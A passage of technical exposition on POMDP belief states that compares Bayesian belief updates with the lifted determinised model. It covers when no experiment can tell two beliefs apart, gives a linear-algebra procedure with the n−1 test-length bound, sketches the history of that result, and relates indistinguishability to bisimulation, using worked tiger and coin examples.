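The construction comes from automata theory. A non-deterministic automaton reads a word letter by letter, and a letter may allow several next states. The automaton accepts the word if some path through it ends in an accepting state. To make it deterministic, we track the set of states it could be in. If the letter a can take state x to either x or y, the deterministic version moves from {x} to {x, y} on reading a. A set is accepting if any of its members is.

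Silva, Bonchi and colleagues (2013), in *Generalizing determinization from automata to coalgebras*, showed that this "powerset construction" is one case of a general method. (A coalgebra describes a system abstractly by its states, outputs and transitions.) The method replaces single states with structured collections of states and extends the output and transition maps to those collections. It gives the powerset construction when the collections are sets, and the two maps of the lifted POMDP when they are probability distributions.

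One of Silva and colleagues' examples is Michael Rabin's probabilistic automaton, in which each state has an output between 0 and 1 and each letter leads to a random next state. Determinising it assigns each word a number, which can be read as the probability of accepting that word. This loses no information, because the automaton produces a single output at the end of the word, which depends only on the final distribution over states. In general, they describe the behaviour of such a machine as one output distribution for each input word. An agent in a POMDP, however, receives an observation at every step and can compare it with earlier ones.

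### Averaging over the observations

The two transition maps fit together exactly, because the pushed-forward belief is the weighted average of the possible updated beliefs. In that average, the divisor in Bayes' rule cancels:

Σ_o P(o | b, a) × (b M_ao / P(o | b, a)) = Σ_o b M_ao = b T_a.

The sum runs over the observations that can occur. For an agent that listens when its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, the average is 0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is the pushed-forward belief. So an agent cannot expect listening to make it more confident that the tiger is on the left, though it can expect to become more confident about one side or the other.

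The averaging rule does not single out Bayes' rule. An agent that ignored the report and stayed at 0.85 would satisfy it too. A stricter requirement is that the updated belief, together with the probability of the observation, should give back the joint kernel. Suppose that from b, after action a, the observation o arrives with probability P(o | b, a), and that one then draws the next hidden state from a belief b_o that depends only on b, a and o. For the pairs (o, s') to have the right probabilities, we need

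P(o | b, a) b_o(s') = Σ_s b(s) M_ao(s, s').

Dividing by P(o | b, a) leaves one possible b_o, the Bayes update. The update is arbitrary only for observations with probability zero, which never occur. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, builds the theory of belief updating on this uniqueness. Virgo calls a machine unifilar if its output is random but its next state is a function of its current state, input and output. Beliefs updated by Bayes' rule form such a machine.

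The identity also holds for continuous states. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, keeps only the mean and covariance of a Gaussian belief, and Virgo derives a version of it from the same construction. Suppose the filter predicts a position with mean 0 and variance 4, and the sensor adds independent noise of variance 4. After a reading r, the belief has mean r/2 and variance 2. The readings have variance 8, so the updated means have variance 2. Adding this to the variance within each updated belief gives 4, the predicted variance.

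### Splitting a pushed-forward belief

Kori and Watanabe run this calculation in the other direction, splitting a pushed-forward belief by observation. They call this step belief decomposition. For a distribution b, let Z_o be the total probability that b gives to states with observation o. The decomposition assigns weight Z_o to the belief obtained by restricting b to those states and dividing by Z_o.

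After the agent moves east in a row of four squares, but before it looks, its pushed-forward belief is 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for squares 1 to 4. This is a weighted average of the two beliefs it could hold after looking: certainty that it is in square 3, the goal, with weight 0.333, and its belief after not seeing the goal, with weight 0.667.

For the noisy reports of the tiger problem, the state can be the pair of the tiger's position and the latest report. From 0.85, listening gives these probabilities:

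| | Report "left" | Report "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| Total (weight of the part) | 0.745 | 0.255 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the beliefs 0.970 and 0.5.

Virgo noticed a resemblance between belief updating and determinisation but left the exact relation to future work. Baltieri and colleagues did not explore how their lifted distributions relate to the beliefs of the belief MDP. Kori and Watanabe prove, directly from their condition on the splitting, that averaging the parts of a belief-system transition back together gives the determinised transition of Silva and colleagues.

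The two constructions differ most clearly when the agent can see the state. Kori and Watanabe prove that their construction then returns the original system, because every belief the agent can reach assigns probability 1 to a single state. Determinisation still produces distributions spread over several states. After a visible coin toss, for example, the agent is certain of the result, but the lifted map gives (0.5, 0.5).

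### Three lasting coins

The lifted map keeps the prediction for each future step but not the dependence between steps. Suppose a box holds three coins. One always gives 0, one is fair, and one always gives 1. Someone picks a coin and the agent tosses it repeatedly, seeing each result but not which coin it is. The hidden state is the coin, and tossing never changes it.

The beliefs below list probabilities in the order (always 0, fair, always 1). Under the mixture (1/2, 0, 1/2), the coin is equally likely to be either of the two fixed coins, while under (0, 1, 0) it is certainly the fair one. Both beliefs give probability 1/2 to a 1 on the next toss. The lifted map leaves both unchanged, so in the lifted POMDP they also give probability 1/2 to a 1 on every later toss.

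But the two beliefs give different probabilities to pairs of results:

| First two tosses | Mixture of the fixed coins | Certainly the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The difference comes from the Bayes update. After the first toss gives a 1, the mixture puts probability 1 on the coin that always gives 1. The second toss is then certain to give a 1, so the probability of two 1s is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The belief in the fair coin does not change after the first toss, so under it the probability of two 1s is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For ten 1s in a row, the probability is 1/2 under the mixture and 1/1024 under the fair coin.

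To see exactly what the lifted map leaves out, take any two actions a and a'. The lifted probability that the second observation is o' is

b T_a M_a'o' 1 = Σ_o b M_ao M_a'o' 1,

where 1 is a column of ones. The right-hand side adds up the probabilities of every two-step sequence that ends in o'. For the mixture, the sum for a second toss of 1 is 1/2 + 0, and for the fair coin it is 1/4 + 1/4. One can therefore compute the lifted prediction from the probabilities of whole sequences, but not the other way round. Suppose an experimenter drew a new coin for every pair of tosses and kept all the first results in one shuffled list and all the second results in another. Both lists would be about half 1s under either belief. Keeping the pairs together would reveal the difference almost at once.

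The lifted POMDP is itself a process, but running it gives a wrong answer. Its state moves deterministically, so its observations are independent of one another, and it assigns probability 1/4 to two 1s from the mixture as well.

The lifted model is also no use for planning when the agent can learn from observations as it acts. In the lifted version of the tiger problem, an agent that starts at (0.5, 0.5) stays there, because listening doesn't change its belief and opening a door resets it to (0.5, 0.5). Opening a door therefore always has an expected reward of −45, so the agent's best plan is to listen forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, that earns −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. An agent that uses the reports, and opens a door once one side has two more reports than the other, earns about 19.4.

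### Observation labels and when they matter

The ordinary belief MDP uses the Bayes update, so it does not have this problem. It drops the observation labels, but this is harmless for planning. An action's value depends on Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(new belief after o), and observations that lead to the same belief have the same V, so we can add their probabilities. If the reward depends on the observation, the planner can average it into the expected reward for taking a in b.

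Without labels or rewards, however, the belief MDP does not specify what the agent will observe. For example, three beliefs assign probability 1 to a single coin, and tossing the coin leads from each of them back to itself with probability 1. These three transitions have the same form, although one coin always gives 0 and another always gives 1.

Baltieri and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare two systems through their belief MDPs. Their test, a form of bisimulation, counts beliefs as equivalent if they have equal chances of moving into each class of equivalent beliefs. If all beliefs are put into a single class, each one moves into that class with probability 1, so they all pass. They credit Virgo with pointing this out. They considered making the state itself an output, but then two systems with different hidden states could not match at all. Rewards could also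 serve as outputs, but predictive processing does not usually have any. They settled on the lifted POMDP, which keeps an observation map but, as the coin example shows, cannot detect correlations between observations.

The observation-labelled belief MDP avoids both problems because it keeps transitions with different labels separate even when they end in the same belief. The belief that gives the fair coin probability 1 now has two transitions back to itself, labelled 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2. A belief that gives a fixed coin probability 1 has only one. The probability of a sequence of observations is the product of the probabilities along the path with those labels.

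| Process | Next state from b | Observations | Two 1s from the mixture | Two 1s from the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief MDP | Bayes update, at random | Dropped | Not specified | Not specified |
| Observation-labelled belief MDP | Bayes update, at random | Kept on each transition | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Lifted POMDP | b T_a, with certainty | Kept at each step | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Virgo proves a general version of this for unifilar machines with discrete probabilities. Each state of such a machine corresponds to exactly one "controlled stochastic process", a rule that gives the probability of every finite sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs, with no output depending on later inputs. A step in the machine corresponds to fixing the process's first input and conditioning on its first output.

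Labelling the transitions with the beliefs themselves would make too many distinctions. In Spaan's two-state example, it would separate the two beliefs that each put all probability on one state, even though no observation can distinguish them. With observation labels, every transition from either belief carries the same label.

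## When no experiment can tell two beliefs apart

Spaan's two states cannot be told apart because they always produce the same observation, but other cases are harder to spot. Even in a POMDP where no two states behave alike, two beliefs can differ in most of their entries and still assign the same probability to everything the agent might observe. For any two beliefs in a finite POMDP, a short calculation determines whether they can be told apart.

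### Tests

A test is a finite sequence of actions and observations, t = a₁o₁a₂o₂…a_k o_k. Its probability from a belief b is the chance of receiving those observations, in that order, if the hidden state starts out distributed according to b and the agent takes those actions:

P(t | b) = b M_{a₁o₁} M_{a₂o₂} ⋯ M_{a_k o_k} 1,

where 1 is a column of ones. Everything to the right of b multiplies out to a single column vector, the test vector v_t. Its entry for state s is the probability of the test when the world starts in s, so P(t | b) = b v_t is an average of these entries, weighted by the belief.

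We build a test's vector backwards from the end of the test. The empty test, which has no actions or observations, has probability 1 from every state, so its vector is the column of ones. If v_t is the vector for a test t, then M_ao v_t is the vector for the longer test that starts with action a and observation o and continues with t.

In the tiger problem, the test "listen, hear left, listen, hear left" has the vector (0.7225, 0.0225). The test's probability is 0.3725 from the belief (0.5, 0.5) and 0.6175 from (0.85, 0.15).

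Two beliefs are indistinguishable if they give the same probability to every test of every length. Paz (1971), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Automata*, calls them equivalent distributions. The book's "stochastic sequential machine" is a POMDP without rewards, written with the joint kernel.

Beliefs can change over time even when no experiment can tell them apart. The sensor that beeps when a person changes rooms has probability 0.3 of beeping whichever room the person is in, so every test has the same probability from both rooms, and all beliefs about the person's position are indistinguishable. A listener who starts at (0.9, 0.1) swaps the two probabilities at every beep, but nothing the listener hears can show whether the 0.9 was initially on the correct room.

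### Adaptive and random policies

A test fixes its actions in advance. An agent can also choose each action based on what it has seen, pick actions at random, or stop once it has seen enough. None of this lets it tell apart two beliefs that no fixed sequence of actions can tell apart.

Any history h is also a test, since both are sequences of actions and observations. As in the proof that the belief is a sufficient statistic, the probability of h under a policy π is

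P_π(h | b) = c_π(h) × b v_h,

where c_π(h), the policy's own factor, does not depend on the belief. If b and b' are indistinguishable, then b v_h = b' v_h, and multiplying both sides by the same c_π(h) gives P_π(h | b) = P_π(h | b'). So every policy gives every history the same probability from both beliefs.

Conversely, if some test has different probabilities from b and b', an agent can take the test's actions regardless of what it observes. Then c_π(h) = 1 for the test's history h, so the probability of h differs between the two beliefs. Fixed sequences of actions can therefore distinguish exactly the same pairs of beliefs as policies in general.

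If no finite experiment can tell two beliefs apart, an infinite one cannot either, because the probabilities of the finite histories determine the probability of every event in an infinite run, such as "the agent hears 'left' infinitely often".

Adaptive policies can still tell two beliefs apart more quickly. Suppose the first observation indicates which of two boxes is worth opening. An agent that uses this observation always opens the informative box. An agent with a fixed plan opens it only some of the time, so the probabilities of what it observes also differ between the two beliefs, but by less.

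The proof holds the policy fixed and changes only the distribution of the hidden state. Two agents with indistinguishable beliefs b and b' may still behave differently if each chooses actions based on its own belief, and someone watching could then tell the agents apart. That difference comes from how the agents choose actions, and their observations still give neither of them any evidence about which belief is right.

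### A difference that every test vector misses

Write δ = b − b' for the difference between two beliefs. The beliefs are indistinguishable exactly when δ v_t = 0 for every test t, in other words when δ is orthogonal to every test vector. Darwin and Kiefer (2020), in *Equivalence of Hidden Markov Models with Continuous Observations*, describe this as well known for finite sets of observations, and they prove it for continuous ones. (A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions.)

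A vector that is orthogonal to several others is also orthogonal to all their linear combinations. With n hidden states, the test vectors span a space V of dimension at most n, even though there are infinitely many tests. At most n tests, chosen so that their vectors form a basis of V, are therefore enough to determine whether any two beliefs can be told apart.

If V has dimension n, only δ = 0 is orthogonal to all of it, so any two different beliefs are distinguishable. In the tiger problem, for example, the all-ones vector and the vector (0.85, 0.15) for hearing "left" span the whole space. If V has dimension 1, every test vector is a multiple of the all-ones vector. The entries of each belief sum to 1, so the entries of δ sum to zero and all beliefs are indistinguishable, as in Spaan's example and the two rooms.

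The same algebra shows that Bayes' rule never separates indistinguishable beliefs. Suppose δ is orthogonal to every test vector, and the agent takes action a and receives o. For any test t,

(b M_ao − b' M_ao) v_t = δ (M_ao v_t) = 0,

because M_ao v_t is itself a test vector. Taking t to be the empty test shows that b M_ao and b' M_ao have the same sum, which is the divisor in Bayes' rule. So the updated beliefs are again indistinguishable.

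### The procedure

To decide whether two beliefs are indistinguishable, one needs a basis of V. The following steps find one.

1. Start a list that contains only the all-ones vector.
2. Take the next vector v on the list and compute M_ao v for every action a and observation o.
3. Add each product to the list if it is not a linear combination of the vectors already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector on the list remains to be processed.

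The vectors on the list are linearly independent, so there are never more than n of them and the procedure always stops. When it stops, the span of the list contains the all-ones vector, and multiplying any vector in the span by any M_ao gives another vector in the span. Since each test vector comes from the all-ones vector by such multiplications, the span contains every test vector. Comparing b and b' therefore only requires checking whether δ v = 0 for each v on the list.

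The procedure takes on the order of n³|A||O| arithmetic operations, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations. It multiplies each of at most n vectors by |A||O| matrices, and each product takes about n² multiplications. Checking whether a product is linearly independent of the vectors already listed takes about n² more if one also keeps an orthogonal version of the list. One subtracts from the new vector its components along the orthogonal vectors, and a remainder of zero means that the new vector is a linear combination of the old ones. For 100 states and ten action-observation pairs, the total is around ten million operations, whereas there are 10⁹⁹ tests of length 99.

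The calculation can also run forwards, as in *Equivalence and Reduction of Hidden Markov Models* (Balasubramanian, 1993), which does this for models without actions. It starts from δ, multiplies it repeatedly by the matrices, keeps the linearly independent results, and checks that each of them predicts a total of zero for every observation. This takes as much computation in the worst case as the backward version and can stop at the first failure, but it must start again for each new pair of beliefs. The backward version builds its list only once, and then each comparison takes at most n² multiplications.

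### Single-use coins

The simplest case in which all states can be told apart but some beliefs cannot uses coins that work only once. There are four hidden states, and the only action is to toss the coin. In three of the states, the agent holds an unused coin that always gives 0, always gives 1, or is fair. After one toss, the process moves to the fourth state, "spent", where every further toss gives a blank.

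The procedure starts from (1, 1, 1, 1), with the states in the order always 0, fair, always 1, spent. The matrix for each result gives one new vector:

| Test | Always 0 | Fair | Always 1 | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss, see 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss, see 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss, see a blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three vectors are linearly independent. The fourth is the first minus the second and third, so it is not added to the list. The next round produces nothing new either, so the procedure stops with three vectors. After a 0 or a 1 the coin is always spent, so the matrix for either result turns any vector v into the corresponding row of the table multiplied by v's last entry. The matrix for a blank does the same with the last row.

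Three independent vectors among four states leave one direction orthogonal to them all. To find it, we need a vector x with x₁ + x₂/2 = 0, x₂/2 + x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 0. Up to scale, the only solution is

(1/2, −1, 1/2, 0).

This is the difference between the belief (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), an even mixture of the two fixed coins, and the belief (0, 1, 0, 0), certainty that the coin is fair, so the two beliefs are indistinguishable. Any two of the four states can still be told apart, because a single toss gives 0 with probability 1, 1/2, 0 and 0 respectively, and the last two differ in their probability of giving a blank. Someone who looked only for indistinguishable pairs of states would find none and might wrongly conclude that every difference between beliefs matters.

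Before the toss, one person is certain that the coin is fair, and another is certain that it is fixed but has no idea which way. Both expect a 0 with probability 1/2. If the toss gives 0, the first concludes that a fair coin happened to land on 0, and the second concludes that the coin could only have given 0. They now hold the same belief about the present state, which is "spent", but they will always disagree about whether the coin was fair.

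Other beliefs about the unused coin fall into similar groups. A toss can reveal only the chance of seeing a 0, which is the belief in the always-0 coin plus half the belief in the fair one. The beliefs (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0) all make this chance 0.6. If one draws the beliefs about the three unused coins as a triangle, the groups are parallel line segments. Paz gives the same picture for machines with three states and two independent test vectors. At the corners for the two fixed coins the segment shrinks to a point, so certainty that the coin always gives 0 can be told apart from every other belief.

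### Tests of length n − 1 suffice

One toss is enough for the single-use coins. In general, two beliefs may agree on all short tests and differ on longer ones, but with n hidden states, two beliefs that agree on every test of length n − 1 or less agree on every test.

To prove it, let V_k be the span of the vectors of all tests of length at most k. V₀ contains only the multiples of the all-ones vector, so its dimension is 1. V_{k+1} is the span of the all-ones vector and all the products M_ao v with v in V_k, so it depends only on V_k. If V_{k+1} = V_k for some k, then V_{k+2} = V_{k+1} as well, and the spaces never grow again. The dimension therefore rises by at least 1 at every step until it stops for good. Since it starts at 1 and cannot exceed n, it can rise at most n − 1 times, so V_{n−1} contains every test vector.

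If V has dimension r, tests of length r − 1 are enough. Shorter tests are redundant, because the probability of each is the sum of the probabilities of its extensions by one fixed action and each possible observation.

The three lasting coins, which don't change when tossed, reach the limit with n = 3. Tests of length 1 give the vectors (1, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1), which together with the all-ones vector span only two dimensions. As with the single-use coins, these tests cannot detect a difference between beliefs in the direction (1/2, −1, 1/2). The test "1, then 1" can, because the dot product of its vector (0, 1/4, 1) with that direction is 1/4. Any two different beliefs about these coins can therefore be told apart.

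The bound of n − 1 cannot be lowered for any n. Suppose the hidden state is one of n coins and never changes, and each coin has a different chance p of giving a 1. A test of length k that contains j 1s has probability p^j (1 − p)^{k−j}, which is a polynomial in p of degree k. Tests up to length k therefore span at most k + 1 dimensions, so spanning n dimensions requires tests of length n − 1.

Suppose one of four coins is tossed repeatedly, and their chances of a 1 are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The beliefs (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) and (0, 3/4, 0, 1/4) about which coin is being tossed both give a 1 on the first toss with probability 1/2 and two 1s in a row with probability 1/3, so they agree on all tests of length 2. But three 1s in a row have probability 2/9 under the first belief and 5/18 under the second.

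### Comparing two models

The same method compares beliefs in two different POMDPs that share their actions and observations. One combines the models into a single POMDP with no transitions between the two sets of states, and gives each belief probability zero on the other model's states. If the models have n and m states, the combined POMDP has n + m, so tests of length n + m − 1 suffice. Paz proves this for machines with given starting distributions.

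Suppose an agent in the tiger problem doesn't know whether its hearing is 85% or 65% accurate, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Each model has two states, so tests of length 3 are guaranteed to reveal any difference, but here length 2 is enough. The first report is "left" with probability 1/2 under both models, but two successive reports match with probability 0.745 if the accuracy is 85% and 0.545 if it is 65%.

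### Readings on a continuous scale

The procedure goes through the possible observations one by one, so it cannot handle a sensor that can return any real number. Darwin and Kiefer study this case for hidden Markov models in which each transition emits a number drawn from a probability density. Two beliefs are still indistinguishable exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every test vector.

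An obvious shortcut is to give each density its own label and treat the labels as the observations. If two beliefs are indistinguishable in the labelled model, they are also indistinguishable in the original. But beliefs that are distinguishable in the labelled model may be indistinguishable in the original. One of their examples repeats the coin example with densities in place of coins. One state draws its reading from the uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1, while another draws it with equal probability from the density 2x or the density 2(1 − x). The average of 2x and 2(1 − x) is 1, the uniform density, so the readings from the two states have the same distribution even though the labels differ.

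When observations are continuous, each density can be written as a linear combination of a few linearly independent densities, which then serve as the observations. Darwin and Kiefer prove that this method decides in polynomial time whether two beliefs can be told apart when the densities are built from Gaussian, exponential and piecewise polynomial functions.

### Testers with fewer options

The definition of indistinguishable beliefs allows the tester to try any action for any length of time. A tester with fewer options may be unable to tell apart two beliefs that are distinguishable under this definition.

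An agent that follows one fixed policy sees only the histories that the policy allows. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem opens the left door at every step and does not observe its rewards. Each report is then "left" or "right" with probability 1/2, whatever the agent believed at the start. If opening doors is the only action, every test vector is a multiple of the all-ones vector, so this agent cannot tell any two beliefs apart.

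A single policy can also distinguish every pair of beliefs that any policy can distinguish. If it gives every action some positive probability after every history, as uniform random choice does, then c_π(h) is never zero, and any two beliefs that some test separates will give different probabilities to some history. This may take a long time, because the sequence of actions that matters may be rare. With 20 hidden states and three actions, a test may need one particular sequence of 19 actions, which random choice produces about once in 1.2 billion attempts.

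For a policy between these extremes, the bound on test length depends on the policy's memory. If the policy has m memory states, each pair of a memory state and a hidden state can be treated as one state of a larger model in which the agent's own actions count as observations. That model has nm states, so histories of length nm − 1 are enough to distinguish any two beliefs that the policy can ever tell apart.

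More beliefs also become indistinguishable when the horizon is limited. Paz calls two distributions k-equivalent if they agree on all tests of length up to k. The two beliefs about four lasting coins are 2-equivalent, so an agent with two tosses left loses nothing by treating them as the same. After an action and observation, however, k-equivalent beliefs are guaranteed to agree only on tests of length up to k − 1. An agent that replaced one of the coin beliefs with the other and kept tossing would make wrong predictions from the third toss on.

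### One run, restarts and copies

A single run produces only one history, so it does not reveal test probabilities. Suppose an unused single-use coin is either the always-0 coin or the always-1 coin. One belief assigns probability 0.85 to the always-0 coin, and another assigns 0.5 to each. These beliefs are distinguishable because a 0 has probability 0.85 under the first and 0.5 under the second. But a run contains only one informative toss. A 0 favours the first belief by a factor of 1.7, and no later observation can add to that evidence.

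To measure a test's probability, the tester has to restart the process many times, drawing the hidden state from the same distribution each time, so that the test's frequency approaches its probability. The tester need only try the tests whose vectors are on the procedure's list, because two beliefs that agree on those tests agree on every test. If the beliefs are indistinguishable, no number of restarts will tell them apart, because the runs are independent and each has the same distribution under both beliefs.

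Whether two beliefs can be told apart depends on what a restart resets. If the tester could restore the same single-use coin to its unused state and toss it again, the tester could tell a mixture of fixed coins from a fair coin. Alternatively, the tester could send in copies of the agent that share both the coin and its random outcomes, so that copies doing the same thing at the same moment see the same result.

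| What two trials share | Chance that they match, mixture of fixed coins | Chance that they match, fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each draws a new coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The coin, but not the outcome of chance | 1 | 1/2 |
| The coin and the outcome of chance | 1 | 1 |

Only the second row separates the two beliefs.

The third row uses the definition for several agents in one environment from Armstrong (2018), *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. Armstrong calls two environments equivalent if, under every policy, they give the same probabilities to what follows each history, so a lone agent cannot tell them apart. Two environments are "counterfactually equivalent" if even a group of agents for whom every chance event turns out the same way cannot tell them apart. Counterfactual equivalence implies equivalence, but the converse fails.

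Armstrong's example offers a choice between two actions, each of which leads to one of two equally likely outcomes. In one environment, chance determines each action's outcome independently. In the other, a hidden starting state determines both, so that either both actions would give their first outcome or both would give their second. An agent can take only one action, and it sees each outcome with probability 1/2 in both environments. If two agents in the same environment take different actions and compare results, their outcomes match half the time in the first environment and always in the second.

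Armstrong also proves that any POMDP is counterfactually equivalent, for any fixed number of steps, to one in which only the initial state is random. The single-use coins are a simple example, since a mixture of two fixed coins replaces the randomness of a fair toss with uncertainty about which coin it is. So over a limited number of steps, no experiment can show whether random outcomes are determined as they happen or were all fixed at the start.

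The deterministic version may need many more states. To reproduce m tosses of the same fair coin, it needs a hidden state for each of the 2^m possible sequences of results. Armstrong's general construction uses far more states than necessary. For an environment with five states and a single step, it produces about 488 million, although a deterministic environment with eight is enough.

### Who proved what

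The question predates AI research on POMDPs. Balasubramanian writes that Blackwell and Koopmans seem to have been the first to pose it, in 1957, for Markov chains in which an observer sees only a function of the state. Gilbert gave a more general but still partial answer in 1959. Both papers used linear algebra.

Paz names Carlyle's work of 1961, 1965 and 1967 as the basis for the book's treatment of equivalence, and credits Bacon, Even and Ott, among others, with later additions and simplifications. In the book's notes, Paz does not say who first proved which theorem. In *State-calculable stochastic sequential machines, equivalences, and events* (1965), Carlyle studies machines in which the present state, the input and the output determine the next state. An agent that starts certain of such a machine's state remains certain. For this class, Carlyle shows that merging equivalent states always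 leads to the same reduced machine.

Paz's 1971 book proves the bound of n − 1 for every finite machine. It also proves that two distributions are equivalent exactly when they agree on a finite set of independent test vectors. The bound alone makes the question decidable, since there are finitely many tests of length up to n − 1, but trying them all takes exponential time. Balasubramanian therefore credits Paz with placing the problem in co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is a single test of length at most n − 1 that has different probabilities under the two beliefs. This credit slightly understates Paz's contribution, because the book's proof contains the main idea of the fast procedure, which is to extend only the linearly independent vectors. But Paz left the step-by-step algorithm as an exercise and gave no running time.

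Tzeng (1992), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for the Equivalence of Probabilistic Automata*, gave a polynomial-time method for deciding whether two probabilistic automata are equivalent. A probabilistic automaton reads a word and then accepts it with some probability. Whether Tzeng's method was the first depends on how broadly the problem is defined, since *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* credits Schützenberger with an earlier polynomial-time result for weighted automata, which include probabilistic automata.

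Tzeng's machines produce no observations along the way, but a construction Balasubramanian gave for hidden Markov models can also turn a POMDP into such a machine. Each pair of an action and an observation becomes a single letter. On reading the letter (a, o) in state s, the automaton moves according to M_ao, and any leftover probability goes to an extra state that the automaton can never leave. If only the original states accept, the probability of accepting a word equals the probability of the corresponding test. An algorithm for automata can therefore decide whether two beliefs are indistinguishable.

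Balasubramanian's thesis, submitted in 1992 and issued as an MIT technical report in January 1993, gives a condition for two prior distributions on the same hidden Markov model to generate the same process. Their difference must predict zero for every observation and continue to do so however the model evolves. The first version of the algorithm for checking this takes on the order of n⁴k operations for n states and k observations, because it repeats a full elimination for every new vector. Keeping an orthogonal basis reduces this to n³k. The same argument holds with actions, except that k then counts action-observation pairs.

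These running times assume exact arithmetic. The independence check tests whether a remainder is exactly zero, and rounding can turn a zero into a tiny number or the reverse. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues had to deal with this problem when they implemented Tzeng's algorithm in *Language Equivalence for Probabilistic Automata*. They also propose a randomised algorithm whose probability of error the user can make as small as desired.

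## Bisimulation and other rival definitions of equivalent beliefs

Indistinguishability compares the probabilities of whole sequences of observations. Computer scientists who study interacting processes usually compare systems one step at a time, using a relation called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same outputs now and have the same chances of moving to bisimilar states next. For beliefs, bisimulation and indistinguishability can coincide, but only if the definition of bisimulation keeps track of which observation leads to which next belief. Several published definitions do not, and some of them treat beliefs as equivalent when a short experiment would distinguish them.

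### Bisimulation of hidden states

The definition uses equivalent states to say which states are equivalent, so one starts from a proposed grouping and checks it. Suppose we sort the hidden states of a POMDP into classes. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy

Σ M_ao(s, s') = Σ M_ao(t, s'), summing over the states s' in C,

for every action a, observation o and class C. Each side is the probability of receiving o and landing in C. Two states are bisimilar if at least one such grouping puts them in the same class.

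We can find the coarsest grouping that works by starting with all the states in one class and repeatedly splitting any class whose members have different values for one of these sums, until nothing splits. Each split adds a class, so n states need at most n − 1 splits. With the sensor that beeps when a person changes rooms, a beep is equally likely from either room, so the two rooms stay in one class and are bisimilar.

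### From states to beliefs

The simplest extension to beliefs counts b and c as equivalent if they give the same total probability to every class. Hermanns, Krčál and Křetínský (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulation*, mention several published relations of this kind. For the two rooms, the simplest extension correctly makes all beliefs equivalent.

This extension never merges beliefs that an experiment can separate, because every test vector has equal entries for bisimilar states. This is true of the all-ones vector. If a vector v has the value v(C) throughout each class C, then the entry of M_ao v for state s is the sum over classes of v(C) times the probability of receiving o and landing in C after taking a in s. That probability is the same for all states bisimilar to s, so every longer test vector is also constant on classes. A test's probability therefore depends only on how much probability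 the belief gives to each class.

However, the extension separates beliefs that no experiment can tell apart. With the single-use coins, a toss can distinguish any two of the four states, so each state is a class of its own, and two beliefs are equivalent only if they are identical. A belief split evenly between the two fixed coins therefore counts as different from certainty that the coin is fair, although the two beliefs assign the same probabilities to the results of every test.

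The definition goes wrong because it compares the chances of entering each hidden class, as though an observer could see which class the world had entered and so tell which coin it was.

Single states can have the same problem. Suppose that opening one closed box gives the agent a fixed coin, equally likely to be always heads or always tails, and opening another gives it a fair coin. Opening either box produces the same observation, and no single toss afterwards can show which box it was. The boxes are still not bisimilar, because the coins they give are not bisimilar.

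### What the observer sees

Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how bisimulation relates to equality of sequence probabilities as the observer sees less and less. They begin with MDPs, where their bisimulation requires equivalent states to have, for every action, the same distribution of rewards and the same probability of entering each equivalence class. Equal average rewards are not enough, since a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 have the same average but different variances. The sequences they compare come from lists of actions fixed in advance.

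Suppose first that a sequence records every reward and the exact state. Two states with the same sequence probabilities are then bisimilar, because one-step sequences determine the rewards and the transition probabilities. But bisimilar states can have different sequence probabilities. In one example, state s moves to t or t' with probability 1/2 each, while s' always moves to t'. The states t and t' never change, and every step gives a reward of 1. All four states are bisimilar, yet a sequence that enters t has probability 1/2 from s and 0 from s'. The probabilities differ only because t and t' have different names. For the same reason, an exact copy of part of an MDP would count as different from the original.

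They next hide the names, so the observer sees only each reward and the group the state belongs to. Two states share a group if they have the same reward distribution for every action. Bisimilar states now have equal sequence probabilities, but states with equal sequence probabilities need not be bisimilar. The counterexample has the same structure as the two boxes. From s, chance decides at the first step whether the later rewards will be 1s or 2s, and from s' it decides at the second step. Both states give a 0, then a 1, and then an endless run of 1s or of 2s with probability 1/2 each. They are not bisimilar because after the first step the later rewards are already settled from s but not from s'.

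Castro and colleagues then refine the groups by splitting each one according to its members' sequence probabilities, letting the observer see the new groups, and repeating. In the example, one round separates the states where the outcome is settled from the one where it is open, and the next separates s from s'. They prove that the groups left when this process stops are exactly the bisimulation classes. No fixed number of rounds is enough for every MDP, but in an MDP with n states the groups can change at most n − 1 times. Castro and colleagues see a practical use for the result because one can estimate sequence probabilities by sampling runs, without knowing the transition probabilities.

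### Two bisimulations of beliefs

For POMDPs, Castro and colleagues compare beliefs instead of hidden states, and their sequences record rewards and observations. Both of their definitions of bisimulation require equivalent beliefs to have the same reward distribution and the same observation probabilities for every action. Strong belief bisimulation also requires the two updated beliefs to be equivalent after each action and observation. Weak belief bisimulation adds only that the two beliefs must be equally likely to move into each class of equivalent beliefs, whichever observation takes them there.

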